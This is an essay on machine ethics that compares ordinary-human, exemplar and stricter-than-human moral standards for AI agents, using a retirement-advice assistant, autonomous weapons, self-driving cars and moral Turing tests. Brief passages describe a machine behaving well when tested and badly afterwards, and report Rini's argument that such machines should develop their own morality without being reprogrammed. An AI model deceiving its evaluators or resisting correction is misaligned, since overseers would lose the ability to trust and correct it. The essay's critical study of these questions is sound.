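# Which Moral Standard an Artificial Agent Should Be Held To

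## What it means to hold an artificial agent to a moral standard

An artificial moral agent is a machine whose choices people can judge right or wrong, by their effects or the reasons behind them, whether or not the machine can be blamed. Examples include a driverless car that brakes for a pedestrian and a chatbot that gives marriage advice. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied such agents for about 25 years in a field called machine ethics, and they still disagree about how well the machines have to behave.

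In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*, Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000) describe a dilemma for designers choosing a moral standard. Designers could aim for human-like conduct, but this includes immoral acts, which may be unacceptable in a machine. They could instead aim for moral perfection, but that may be more than any computer can work out.

Moral perfection is hard to build into a machine, even though computers are usually good at following instructions exactly. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 attempts to build ethics into machines and describes the obstacles. A machine that chooses the act with the best consequences has to foresee those consequences, put a value on each and add the values up. This can take so much computation that engineers resort to shortcuts, and then somebody has to check that the shortcuts still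 give the right answer. A machine that follows rules needs an amendment for every exception, and the rules can still conflict. Ethicists also disagree about which theory the perfect machine would follow. These problems make "be perfect" a poor specification for an engineer, though they don't prove perfection impossible. Most of the current disagreement is about what to ask for instead.

### Three standards and one awkward conversation

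Suppose a financial-planning firm runs an assistant that talks to clients on its own. A 58-year-old client writes that she plans to retire at 60 and has already told her family, and she asks whether her savings will last. The assistant calculates that her money will run out when she is 76. It can tell her this. It can also bury the number in caveats or send her a link to a general retirement guide, and she would probably go away happy.

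Under the ordinary-human standard, the assistant must behave no worse than a typical person in the same role. Applying this standard first requires a human baseline, the measured performance of the people the assistant is compared with. If researchers watched advisers in a hundred such conversations and the advisers fudged the answer in twenty (an invented figure), an assistant that fudged in twenty or fewer would pass. A regulator who wanted a stricter standard could add a margin, a stated amount by which the assistant must beat the baseline, and let it fudge in only ten.

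The baseline records what advisers do, which can differ greatly from what advisers or the public think they ought to do. Most advisers, for example, would presumably agree that the client should hear the truth. Anyone who wants to score a machine against opinion has to choose whose opinion to use, and Tolmeijer and colleagues find fault with every candidate they consider. Lay opinion varies between cultures, divides individual countries roughly evenly on questions such as abortion, and once broadly supported slavery. Experts in ethics are sometimes as divided as everyone else. The law doesn't cover most everyday moral questions.

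The exemplar standard replaces the typical adviser with an outstandingly good one, or with an ideal judge who knows all the facts and has no bias. A very good adviser would tell the client about the shortfall. She would also notice how much the client has staked on the date, ask what the client most wants from retirement, and show her how three more years of work would change the figures. If the client were writing from a hospital waiting room, the adviser might leave the subject until the next day. This standard has no measured baseline, and somebody has to pick the exemplar. Tolmeijer and colleagues raise the problem of choosing an exemplar for machine virtue in general, noting that it is unclear who decides which virtues matter most or how to find the perfect role model.

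A stricter-than-human standard holds an agent to rules or failure rates that nobody asks of a person. The firm might forbid the assistant to leave any false impression, even a kind one, require it to give the year in its first reply, and tolerate only one lapse in ten thousand conversations. The idea has some intuitive support. Lying is legal in most contexts, as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, yet people would be outraged if supposedly moral machines deceived them all the time.

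A machine can satisfy a stricter-than-human rule and, with the same answer, fall short of the ordinary-human standard, so the three standards do not quite form a ranking from least to most strict. The good adviser who waits a day breaks the rule about giving the year at once. An assistant that keeps the rule to the letter may blurt out the number to a woman whose husband is in surgery, which an ordinary adviser would know not to do.

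### Targets, thresholds and blame

People who seem to disagree about the right standard are sometimes answering different questions. A standard can be a target for designers, a minimum that a regulator or employer requires for the agent to be used, or a basis for blame after something has gone wrong. A firm could train its assistant towards the standard of a moral exemplar while a regulator licenses it at the level of an ordinary adviser, without the two contradicting each other. Medicine works roughly like this, in that teachers teach best practice while the licensing exam has a pass mark well below it.

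The philosopher James Moor wrote in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) that robots "don't have to be perfect to be ethically competent, any more than we do." He also separated competence from permission, since a person could justifiably prefer to choose her own next meal even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose it for her. In other cases, modest competence might be enough because the alternative is bad. Moor's example is the relief effort after Hurricane Katrina, which he calls dangerously incompetent, and where a machine that sent out supplies well enough would have been an improvement. If he is right about both cases, no single threshold of performance applies everywhere. The threshold depends on who would otherwise decide and on whether people want to keep the decision for themselves.

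Blame raises a more basic worry, which is that a moral standard may make no sense for a thing that nobody can blame. Moor's classification of ethical agents helps here. He distinguishes four types:

- An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, down to a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has safety or security considerations in its design, like a cash machine that has to pay out the right amount.
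- An *explicit ethical agent* can pick out the ethically relevant information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict.
- A *full ethical agent* does this too and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the model.

In 2009, Moor thought that sophisticated explicit agents still existed only in science fiction. An assistant that weighs a client's feelings against her need to know is at least doing an explicit agent's job, even if it does the job badly.

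Moor noted in a 2006 paper that many people draw a sharp line between full ethical agents and everything else. Some hold that only full ethical agents are ethical agents, others that no machine can become a full ethical agent, and a person can hold both views. Someone who holds both can still assess the retirement assistant. Moor argues by analogy with a chess program, which has no consciousness and, we can grant, no free will, but plays well because it gets the relevant information and processes it well. He thinks free will seems essential to ethics mainly because humans have temptations to resist, and a designer could leave those out of a machine. Instead of punishing a faulty robot, people can treat it as the cause of the harm and repair it.

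The chess analogy is imperfect because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, while people disagree about what counts as acting morally. This disagreement makes it hard to choose a standard, but the difficulty would remain even if the machine were conscious.

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, reach a similar position by considering the people at risk. They propose deferring the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical. They write that an autonomous system that unknowingly causes harm may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, but that this does not protect the people who get hurt. Its designers therefore need to go beyond ordinary product safety and make the system take account of possible harms when it selects its actions.

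Brey (2014) finds that definitions of a moral agent tend to combine a capacity to reason and act with reference to right and wrong, an expectation that the agent will keep to moral standards, and responsibility for what it does. These go together in adult humans, but people can expect a machine to keep to moral standards without holding it responsible. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, whose view Tolmeijer and colleagues report, call an agent *accountable* for an act if it is the source of the act and the act is open to moral evaluation, and *responsible* only if it also has the right intentional states. Kenneth Himma rejects this revision and reserves "moral agent" for beings with consciousness and intentionality. The retirement assistant would not be a moral agent by his definition, but the client would be just as badly off if it misled her.

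### Judgements, actions, reasons and rates

A standard also has to specify what it governs. This could be the machine's judgements (does it classify misleading a client as wrong?), its actions (does it mislead her?), its reasons (does it tell her the truth because she needs to know, or because a filter blocked the alternative?) or its failure rate over many conversations. A machine can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a good result on an ethics questionnaire is weak evidence of how the same machine will treat a client.

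The best-known tests compare machines with people. In a moral Turing test, judges discuss moral questions with a hidden human and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which at better than chance. Allen, Varner and Zinser noticed that a machine could fail by being recognisably better than the human, so they proposed a comparative moral Turing test. In this version, judges see a human's conduct and a machine's without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if they do not judge it the less moral of the two. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran modified versions of both tests with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. The model passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers seemed too good. Participants compared short written explanations of why an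 act was or was not wrong, so the result concerns judgements and reasons, not actions. The comparative test requires a machine only to match an ordinary human, which some critics think is too low a standard. The original test also has defenders, including Bohn, who argued for it in *The Moral Turing Test* and defended it again in a 2025 reply.

Reasons are the hardest of the four to check. Moor recommended asking the robot to justify its decisions, because humans disagree so often that matching their verdicts proves little. He thought that justifications as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers would establish the robot's competence in the area. Language models have made this test look much less reliable. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, a 2026 study of 13 models, rated their moral explanations by stage of moral development. Human adults mostly reason at stage 4. The models clustered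 at stages 5 and 6, the highest, and some of them gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices of action. Such a model would pass Moor's test because its justifications are well written, even though they don't match its choices.

Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a paper in *Nature* about this problem, told UAB Reporter (2026) that they distinguish moral *performance* from moral *competence*. Performance is producing appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May's group would test for competence by changing the details of a case. The verdict on a lie should depend on whether it is part of planning a surprise party, but not on whether it happens on a Monday. This test examines the machine's reasons without relying on its own account of them or on any view about consciousness. May does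 not think current systems have moral competence, though he allows that future ones might.

### Different rules, or the same rules more reliably

A moral standard can be stricter in content or in reliability. It is stricter in content if it contains different rules, as when the adviser may tell a white lie and the assistant may not. It is stricter in reliability if the rules are the same but the machine must break them less often. Suppose the adviser and the assistant are both forbidden to mislead clients, and the assistant has 100,000 conversations a year in which the temptation arises. At 99% reliability it misleads a thousand people, and at 99.99% it misleads ten. This difference is one reason to require more reliability once a firm has delegated decisions to a machine that acts without a person approving each one. It doesn't settle whether the assistant may tell white lies, because measuring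 reliability requires first deciding what counts as a failure.

Much of the recent argument about language models is over reliability. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) describes early research as recording a rise from near-zero to near-perfect scores, and later research as a search for the "missing 9s", the digits that separate 99% from 99.99%. The paper defends the models, reporting that when frontier models were asked to write a marking guide for the moral analysis of a case, they covered 83–89% of the considerations in human-written guides.

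Knowing the considerations does not guarantee acting on them steadily, however. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine frontier models through three simulated jobs. One of them is close to the retirement case: a prospective customer asks a financial firm's agent about its data policies and plainly wants a direct answer, while the agent has instructions to send a link. The researchers wrote each dilemma in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and ran every combination a hundred times per model. They did not say which choice was right. They looked for four properties that any consistent policy would have, whatever its content:

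- The verdict stays the same when only the wording changes.
- As the stakes rise, the verdict moves in one direction or stays put, and does not swing back and forth.
- Repeated runs of the same case do not come out like coin flips.
- When everyone affected prefers one option and those in authority permit it, the agent takes it.

No model managed this across all three jobs. With the stakes held constant, rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points.

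Libert and colleagues call these properties a floor rather than a target, and conclude that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to such agents. That conclusion seems too strong. The dilemmas were scripted and forced a choice between two options, and the method deliberately uses no human baseline, so it cannot show whether financial advisers would pass. A failure rate averaged over many wordings would still be useful to a regulator, though a rate from a single wording would not. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, also moved violation rates by as much as 48 points. A firm's promise of one lapse in ten thousand conversations therefore applies to a particular model with particular settings, instructions and tools, and to the range of ways its clients are likely to ask.

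## The case for asking no more than ordinary human conduct

A firm might promise that its assistant will mislead only one client in ten thousand. A sceptic can ask why anyone needs that promise, since nobody asks human advisers to make it. Defenders of the ordinary-human standard think this question is often hard to answer. Their four main arguments concern the replacement of people by machines, what is lost by waiting for better machines, consistency in how we judge people and machines, and the kind of morality a machine could have.

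### When a machine replaces a soldier

The argument from substitution goes like this:

1. A person already does a job, and those affected put up with the risk of that person's mistakes.
2. A machine would do the same job and treat them no worse.
3. People have a new complaint about a change only if it leaves them worse off.
4. So nobody has a new complaint when the machine takes over.

Writers on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, have tested this argument hardest. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that armed robots would never be perfectly ethical but could behave better than human soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It could have better sensors than a soldier, and it has no fear or anger. It could also avoid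 "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites this as a likely factor in the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their abuses, which might deter some abuse.

Arkin bases the human side of the comparison on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, which covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to the Sun Journal. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants or damaged their property needlessly. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% of the troops would have treated all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

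These figures are bad, but they are not the baseline that a targeting robot would have to match. As Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, explains, "mistreatment" meant stealing from noncombatants, needlessly destroying property, or hitting or kicking someone. The other answers record attitudes. None of them tells us how often soldiers shoot the wrong person. (The Army's acting surgeon general told reporters that troops with hostile attitudes had not acted on them, which is hard to square with the 10%.)

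The standard of ordinary human conduct can also change. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (2011), Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues studied an infantry brigade in Iraq whose leaders ran ethics discussions around film clips. They found fewer reports of misconduct after the training. The strongest predictor of misconduct was how often and how intensely soldiers had fought. A robot that behaves better than exhausted, untrained troops might therefore not behave better than trained ones, and armies have ways to reduce abuses besides using robots.

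*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, goes beyond "no new complaint" to defend an obligation to deploy autonomous weapons once they follow the laws of war as well, on average, as drones with human operators. On this view, equal compliance is enough because the switch also spares young operators psychological harm and guilt.

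Arkin himself asks for more than parity with the ordinary soldier. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he sets the baseline at outperforming humans, which he thinks robots can do in narrow, well-defined situations, though "not soon and not easily". He also supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. In a later piece, *Counterpoint*, he calls the current level of civilian casualties wholly unacceptable. If that is right, there is little reason to use a robot that only matches that level.

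The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and respect* (2016), objects that even this is "arguably entirely the wrong standard". A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants could not excuse this by pointing out that other soldiers typically kill three. Sparrow suggests that when innocent lives are at stake, the relevant standard is perfection, which we can reasonably expect of people even though they seldom achieve it. Sending out a machine that we expect to break the rules is defensible only if the total number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

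Sparrow also rejects an appeal to the civilians' preferences. Some advocates report that people in Pakistan's tribal areas prefer drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which are more destructive. Sparrow replies that this consent is close to coerced, because the civilians never agreed to face either danger. This is a problem for the substitution argument in general, because if the existing risk was already unjust, the people who bear it still have that complaint, whether or not they gain a new one.

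Part of Sparrow's objection depends on two senses of "expect", to demand and to predict. We can demand perfect compliance from soldiers, but we can't predict it, and a commander who sends a platoon into a city knows that some of its members may abuse civilians. If a predictable failure rate rules out the robot, it is unclear why the same reasoning doesn't rule out the platoon. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also show that a defender of such weapons need not rely only on comparing death tolls. They argue from the rights-based structure of just war theory and treat the fair redistribution of risk as the crucial question.

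Sparrow also worries that a machine cannot show its targets the respect one person owes another, and even a perfect targeting record would not resolve this. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* responds that the weapon meets a basic standard of respect if it acts just as a responsible combatant would. But that standard is higher than the typical combatant's conduct, and Arkin's survey is largely about this gap.

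Much of the disagreement is practical. Sparrow doubts that a machine could tell a badly wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. But he accepts that autonomous weapons might identify targets more reliably than people in submarine warfare or air-to-air combat, where there are few civilians.

### Lives lost while regulators wait

Cars are a better test case for the ordinary-human standard than weapons, because the harm human drivers cause is large and well counted. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND used this to argue against waiting for near-perfect self-driving cars.

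Supporters of allowing self-driving cars on the road earlier argue that a car slightly safer than the average driver would kill fewer people per mile. They add that the cars improve largely by being on the road, where they meet situations their developers did not foresee. A rule that keeps the cars off the road until they are nearly perfect therefore delays the improvement it requires. These supporters conclude that regulators would save more lives by letting the cars in earlier.

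Kalra and Groves compared allowing self-driving cars on the road when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across 500 scenarios, waiting never saved lives over the long run, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, the cars are almost perfect when they go on sale in 2040, and they reach 80% of miles in 30 years because buyers trust them more. They save 580,000 lives by 2070, which is 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

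Nearly all of that difference comes after the cars have become both common and much safer. Cars that were 10% safer and drove a tenth of all miles would prevent about 1% of road deaths, or some 370 a year at the 2016 level. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that early deployment speeds up learning.

The model can't test that premise. As Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain, users supply the pace of adoption, the cars' safety over time, the growth in traffic and the other inputs, and the model works out the deaths that follow. Kalra and Groves do identify the conditions under which waiting would cost few or no lives, namely rapid improvement without widespread use. They call this implausible. That is a reasonable judgement about 2017, but good simulation or a small supervised fleet could make it less so, and measured crash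 rates are now better evidence of how safe the cars are than any scenario from that year. (Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving company at the time. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the report.)

A 10% threshold is also hard to apply. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover the fatality-free distance that would count as evidence of safety. Ten thousand cars could do it in six weeks. A regulator may therefore have to allow a large fleet before there is road evidence that it is safe. This weakens the case for a strict threshold, but it also means that a regulator who adopts the permissive policy must at first trust that the cars are 10% safer.

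In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Phil Koopman raises what seems to me the most damaging objection. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, grants that cars need not be perfect but points out that a lower death toll can hide harm to particular people. Cars killed 7,522 pedestrians in the United States in 2022. If robotaxi passengers never died but the risk to pedestrians tripled, total road deaths would fall from about 40,000 to somewhat over half that, yet every pedestrian would have a new reason to complain.

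Koopman proposes replacing the single average with several limits, all of which a car has to meet. It should cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles, avoid crashes as well as a competent commercial driver, and put no identifiable group at substantially greater risk. It should also break road rules only where a reasonable driver would. Once a car meets every limit, he sees no reason to hold it back for further improvement.

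A defender of the RAND argument can accept most of this, because most of the limits still compare the car with human drivers. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* argues similarly about Waymo robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. The failures call for correction and perhaps tighter conditions, but regulators also need to know how often human drivers do the same and how quickly the company fixes the fault. But a competent commercial driver is better than an average one, so a defender who accepts these limits must require the car to beat the ordinary-human standard in at least one respect. Kalra also thought the right threshold probably lay between bare superiority to the average driver and near-perfection, since a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry.

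### One rule for people and algorithms

A bank officer who refuses a loan may tell the applicant that her income is too irregular. If an algorithm refuses the same loan, critics often want to know how it works inside, though nobody asks how the officer's brain reached the decision.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that algorithms are held to a higher standard of transparency than people. They assume that we should ask the same of two decision-makers unless they differ in some relevant way. They review evidence that human decisions are often opaque, and suggest that critics of algorithms overestimate how much transparency people can offer. We accept explanations of human decisions in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues conclude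 that explanations of the same kind should normally be enough for algorithms, and that demanding an account of the machine's inner workings may ask for more than is necessary or helpful.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, reply that algorithmic and human decision-making do differ in relevant ways, and that in some situations algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency. One area they have in mind is automated transport. After a crash, a newspaper reader may be satisfied to learn that the car mistook the cyclist for a shadow, but an engineer needs to know which component made the mistake and whether an update will fix it. She can inspect the software in a way that she could never inspect a driver's mind.

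When a person gives a reason, we also have background knowledge about people that helps us interpret it, and we lack that knowledge for machines. If a loan officer objects to irregular income, we can guess roughly how she will treat the next applicant. The same guess is risky with a language model, because Libert and colleagues found that rewording alone changed a model's choices almost completely.

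Zerilli and colleagues could answer that the applicant still gains nothing from a diagram of the network. This seems right, and it suggests that the two sides partly have different audiences in mind. The applicant needs a reason she can contest, while an engineer or auditor needs to understand the mechanism well enough to repair it. The consistency argument then establishes only a burden of proof, which requires anyone who asks more of the machine to name the difference that justifies it. Experiments on double standards can show whether people judge machines differently, but not whether they have a good reason to.

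Consistency also doesn't determine how high the shared standard should be. If loan officers give poor explanations, a bank could still be consistent by demanding better ones from both its officers and its artificial agents.

### A human morality or a higher one

We can compare soldiers with robots, or drivers with self-driving cars, because the human and the machine are supposed to follow the same rules. In *Raising good robots* (2017), the philosopher Regina Rini asks whether machines should have human rules in the first place.

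Rini contrasts two pictures of morality. The "Celestial" view, which she finds in Plato, Kant and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, is that moral truth holds for any rational being, whatever its nature. The "Organic" view, which runs from Aristotle through Hume to Bernard Williams, is that morality comes from the nature of the creatures who live by it. If the Celestial view is right and humans are getting morality wrong, machines should be better than us.

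She tests this with a robocar taking your two children to school. Three other children appear on a slippery road, and the car can avoid killing them only by swerving into a flooded ditch, where your two will almost certainly drown. A car that counts every child equally swerves. A Celestial could say that your horror at this is left over from evolution.

The argument for a shared human morality is partly that we would struggle to check a machine whose morality differed from ours. When the Go program AlphaGo made a move in 2016 that baffled experts, its victory showed that it was playing well, but morality has no final score. A machine that had outgrown human ethics and a machine that had gone badly wrong would both make choices that looked senseless to us, and Rini expects that we would shut down either one. Machines that work among people also have to understand human reasons. For example,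 a robot surgeon needs to grasp why a pianist with gangrene might rather die than lose her hand. On this argument, we should therefore train machines to value what we value.

Rini presents this case and then argues against it. If morality depends on a creature's nature, then machines should have their own morality, because they are not born and do not age as we do. She imagines a "First Robot Existentialist" that realizes this and asks why its makers gave it human values. Their honest answer would be that doing so was useful and safe for them. A machine able to understand oppression would find that answer no more comforting than people have.

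She proposes treating such machines like teenagers. They would start with many of our norms, and we would argue with them as they develop their own. We should accept even choices we find unacceptable, provided the machine can give an "intelligible reason", one we can see might move somebody even if it doesn't move us. We should not reprogram it, and should step in only to prevent obvious, immediate harm.

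The objection about oppression is strong for a machine that can reflect on its life and suffer, and much weaker for one that can't. A retirement assistant with no interests of its own loses nothing by having human values. The test of intelligible reasons has the same weakness as Moor's test of justifications, since a language model can give good reasons that don't match its choices.

Even if we accept the argument for shared values, it supports giving artificial agents rules that humans can recognise, but gives no reason to let them break those rules as often as humans do. People can easily understand a car that never runs a red light, or an exceptionally honest adviser, whose values are as human as those of her less honest colleagues.

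### A minimum or a sufficient standard

Suppose the retirement assistant misleads clients in 20 of 100 difficult conversations, as often as the human advisers do. The firm then discovers a fix that would take an afternoon and cut the figure to five. None of the four arguments justifies leaving the assistant as it is. The clients had no new complaint when the assistant replaced the advisers, but they would have one if the firm ignored the fix. Waiting an afternoon would do almost no harm. Consistency would favour the same improvement for the advisers if one were available, and human morality already condemns misleading people.

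The arguments are stronger as a case for a minimum standard. They give regulators a reason to allow a machine that does no worse than people, provided that it doesn't shift the harm onto someone new and that the human conduct it replaces was tolerable. Where people will die because of a delay, as they may with cars, that reason can outweigh the hope of a better machine later. It concerns only permission to use the machine now, so the firm can still owe its clients the afternoon's work.

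## Why comparison with people sets a low bar

An assistant passes a comparative moral Turing test if it seems no less moral than a person. One that misleads clients as often as human advisers do would therefore pass, even if the firm never spent the afternoon needed to fix the problem. A client wants to know whether she can rely on the assistant, but the test only compares it with people, and a machine that nobody should rely on could pass in several ways.

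### Doubts from the test's inventors

Allen, Varner and Zinser designed the comparative test so that a machine could not fail by behaving too well, but a machine can still pass because the person it is compared with behaves badly. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, reports that the three doubted whether a direct comparison was enough, since people often act immorally and in ways we might not accept from machines. Like Moor, DeBaets notes that a machine need not have human temptations. We excuse people partly because they are tempted. A client might partly forgive an adviser who recommends the wrong fund because she needs the commission, but an artificial assistant doesn't need the money.

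Colin Allen returned to the problem in 2006 with different co-authors, and they wrote that being indistinguishable from humans "might set too low a standard" for artificial moral agents.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, agree that a machine which merely matches people could be as fallible as they are, and think it reasonable to demand more. They read the comparative test as a search for the agent that is "unfailingly more moral" across a set of situations. This is a much harder test than being no worse overall. Suppose advisers mislead 20 clients in 100 and the assistant misleads 19. The assistant is no worse overall, but it fails the stricter test if an adviser would have told even one of those 19 clients the truth. Taken literally, the stricter test is almost impossible to pass, because the assistant can at best match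 an adviser who has already done the right thing.

### Fifty minor wrongs and ten grave ones

A machine can also be judged "no worse overall" than a person while doing far more harm, depending on how the judges add up the cases. Suppose a person and a machine each handle the same 1,000 clients (all the figures are invented). The person commits 50 minor wrongs, such as burying a disappointing number in caveats, and each does one unit of harm. The machine handles those 50 cases well but commits 10 grave wrongs in other cases, such as telling a client that her savings will last when they won't, which leads her to give up her job. Each of these does 100 units of harm, so the machine commits fewer wrongs than the person but does 1,000 units of harm compared with the person's 50.

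| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongs committed | 50 | 10 |
| Harm per wrong | 1 | 100 |
| Total harm | 50 | 1,000 |
| Cases handled better than the other did | 10 | 50 |
| Cases handled equally well | 940 | 940 |

When judges compare the machine with the person case by case, they rate the machine better in 50 cases, worse in 10 and equal in 940. This count ignores how bad each wrong was, so the machine passes easily even though it has done 20 times as much harm as the person.

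A judge who read both complete records would probably fail the machine, which the test's definition allows because it does not specify how to combine many cases. But a real test would probably use a sample. If judges see a random 50 of the 1,000 cases, there is about a 60% chance that the sample contains none of the machine's grave wrongs. In that case, they would typically see two or three small failings by the person and none by the machine.

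One repair could be to fail any machine that does worse than the person in even one case. This rule would fail the machine in the example, but it would also fail a machine that committed 10 minor wrongs and did a fifth of the person's harm. It would still pass a machine that copied all 50 of the person's wrongs.

Adding up the harm works better, and it requires only a rough estimate of how much worse a grave wrong is than a minor one. With 10 grave wrongs against 50 minor ones, the machine does more harm if a grave wrong is more than five times as bad. Judges who think it is 20 times as bad will therefore reach the same verdict as those who think it is 500 times as bad. A regulator could also set a separate limit on grave wrongs, much as Koopman proposes several limits for cars, so that being polite in 50 conversations could not offset ruining someone's retirement in 10 others.

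The example assumes that people and machines go wrong in different situations, which is plausible. DeBaets expects artificial agents to lack some human vices but have failings of their own, such as taking a situation too literally, missing deception or body language, or getting stuck in a loop when they need to act.

### Passing for the wrong reasons

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to any moral test based on imitation, partly because a machine can pass while doing worse than it could. For example, a pharmacy robot might be able to check every prescription against the patient's full record in a second, but check only as many as a busy pharmacist manages. It would pass because it matches the pharmacist, even though it lacks her excuse of having no time to check more. What we can fairly demand of an agent depends partly on what it could have done, and a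 comparison with people leaves this out.

They also argue that such a test can miss inadequate reasoning, because an account of an action can hide the reasoning behind it. Suppose the judges read that an adviser told a client her money would run out when she was 76. That account would fit both an assistant that told her because she needed to know and one that would read out her finances to anybody who asked. The judges would give both the same mark, and the difference would show only in later conversations.

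Thomas and Hussain (2023) argue in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* that someone can be very good at calling actions right or wrong without ever doing anything right, like a person who correctly says that it is good to help a neighbour but never helps one. They conclude that the moral Turing test measures skill at applying moral words, even in the version that uses descriptions of actions. This is a little unfair to that version, because Allen, Varner and Zinser wanted descriptions of things the person and the machine had actually done, and an accurate description of a real act is evidence about conduct. The criticism does apply to tests of written moral explanations, such as the one GPT-4 passed. Aharoni and colleagues, who ran that test, doubted that current language models have moral intelligence, noting that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention.

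Aharoni and colleagues also expect a language model to behave differently from people in other circumstances, sometimes for the worse, because its architecture is very different. After a hundred good conversations, a manager can therefore predict how an assistant will handle the next one less reliably than how a human adviser would.

Deception makes the problem worse, because a machine that could recognise a test might behave well for the judges and badly afterwards. People do this too, which is why firms don't judge staff only by how they behave when an inspector visits.

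### Checking the design instead

Arnold and Scheutz would verify a system rather than compare it with people. Designers would build the system so that its decisions follow from norms it represents explicitly, and inspectors would check its reasoning to learn how it will act.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm describe a 2004 design by Anderson and colleagues that illustrates what an inspector could check. It scores a possible act against up to seven duties: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, avoiding harm and self-improvement. For each duty, the system multiplies the effect's intensity by its duration and probability, then weighs the results. If a retirement assistant built this way lied to a client, an inspector could find out whether it had given fidelity too little weight or underestimated how long the damage would last. She could also find the fault before any client used the assistant.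 In the 1,000-case example, a sample of 50 conversations would probably miss the grave wrongs, but an inspector who read the rules might see what would cause them.

An agent has to be designed from the start so that its behaviour can be checked. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Engineers get round this by writing programs that they can check, and Arnold and Scheutz are in effect asking for such programs.

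A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and an inspector cannot read a norm off them the way she could in a program with an explicit weight for fidelity. Mathematicians can prove narrow facts about some networks, for example that a tiny change to a picture won't change the label the network gives it. But nobody knows how to state "does not mislead the client" precisely enough for a proof.

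A firm can still verify the parts around the network. Ordinary code can calculate when the client's money will run out, and a checker can block any reply that leaves out the year. But this doesn't guarantee that she understands it, or that the assistant waits a day if she is writing from a hospital. Arnold and Scheutz could answer that this is a reason to keep trained networks away from jobs in which a grave wrong is possible. But a system with explicit rules would be much worse at the conversation. Their proposal is therefore more useful as advice about what to build for dangerous jobs than as a way to assess the language models people already use.

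Even a system with explicit rules can pass verification and behave badly, because verification checks a machine against a specification and, as Allen and colleagues point out, moral behaviour has no clear specification. They describe a machine that works within fixed constraints as having a "bounded morality", inoffensive as long as its designers foresaw the kind of situation it faces. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm trace the difficulty to the logician Arthur Prior, who thought that we could derive our obligations automatically from a complete description of the situation and of the relevant moral rules, though nobody ever has either description in full. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm conclude that engineers should aim for a restricted domain, and that there will probably always be a case outside it where the system fails.

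### Which people belong in the baseline

Both the ordinary-human standard and the comparative test need a human to compare with, and the choice of human can decide the result. Suppose a firm has 100 trained advisers. Ninety of them mislead one client in 100, and the other ten, who are drunk, exhausted or distracted, mislead 40 in 100. The average across all the advisers is 4.9 in 100. People in general, including friends and relatives, would mislead 15 in 100. If the firm's assistant misleads four in 100, it does better than people in general and the average adviser, but worse than the 90 advisers who mislead only one.

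The assistant looks excellent compared with people in general. It is slightly better than the average trained adviser, but it misleads clients four times as often as a trained adviser who is sober and attentive. A firm that reported only the first or second comparison would be telling the truth but omitting the third, which most clients should care about.

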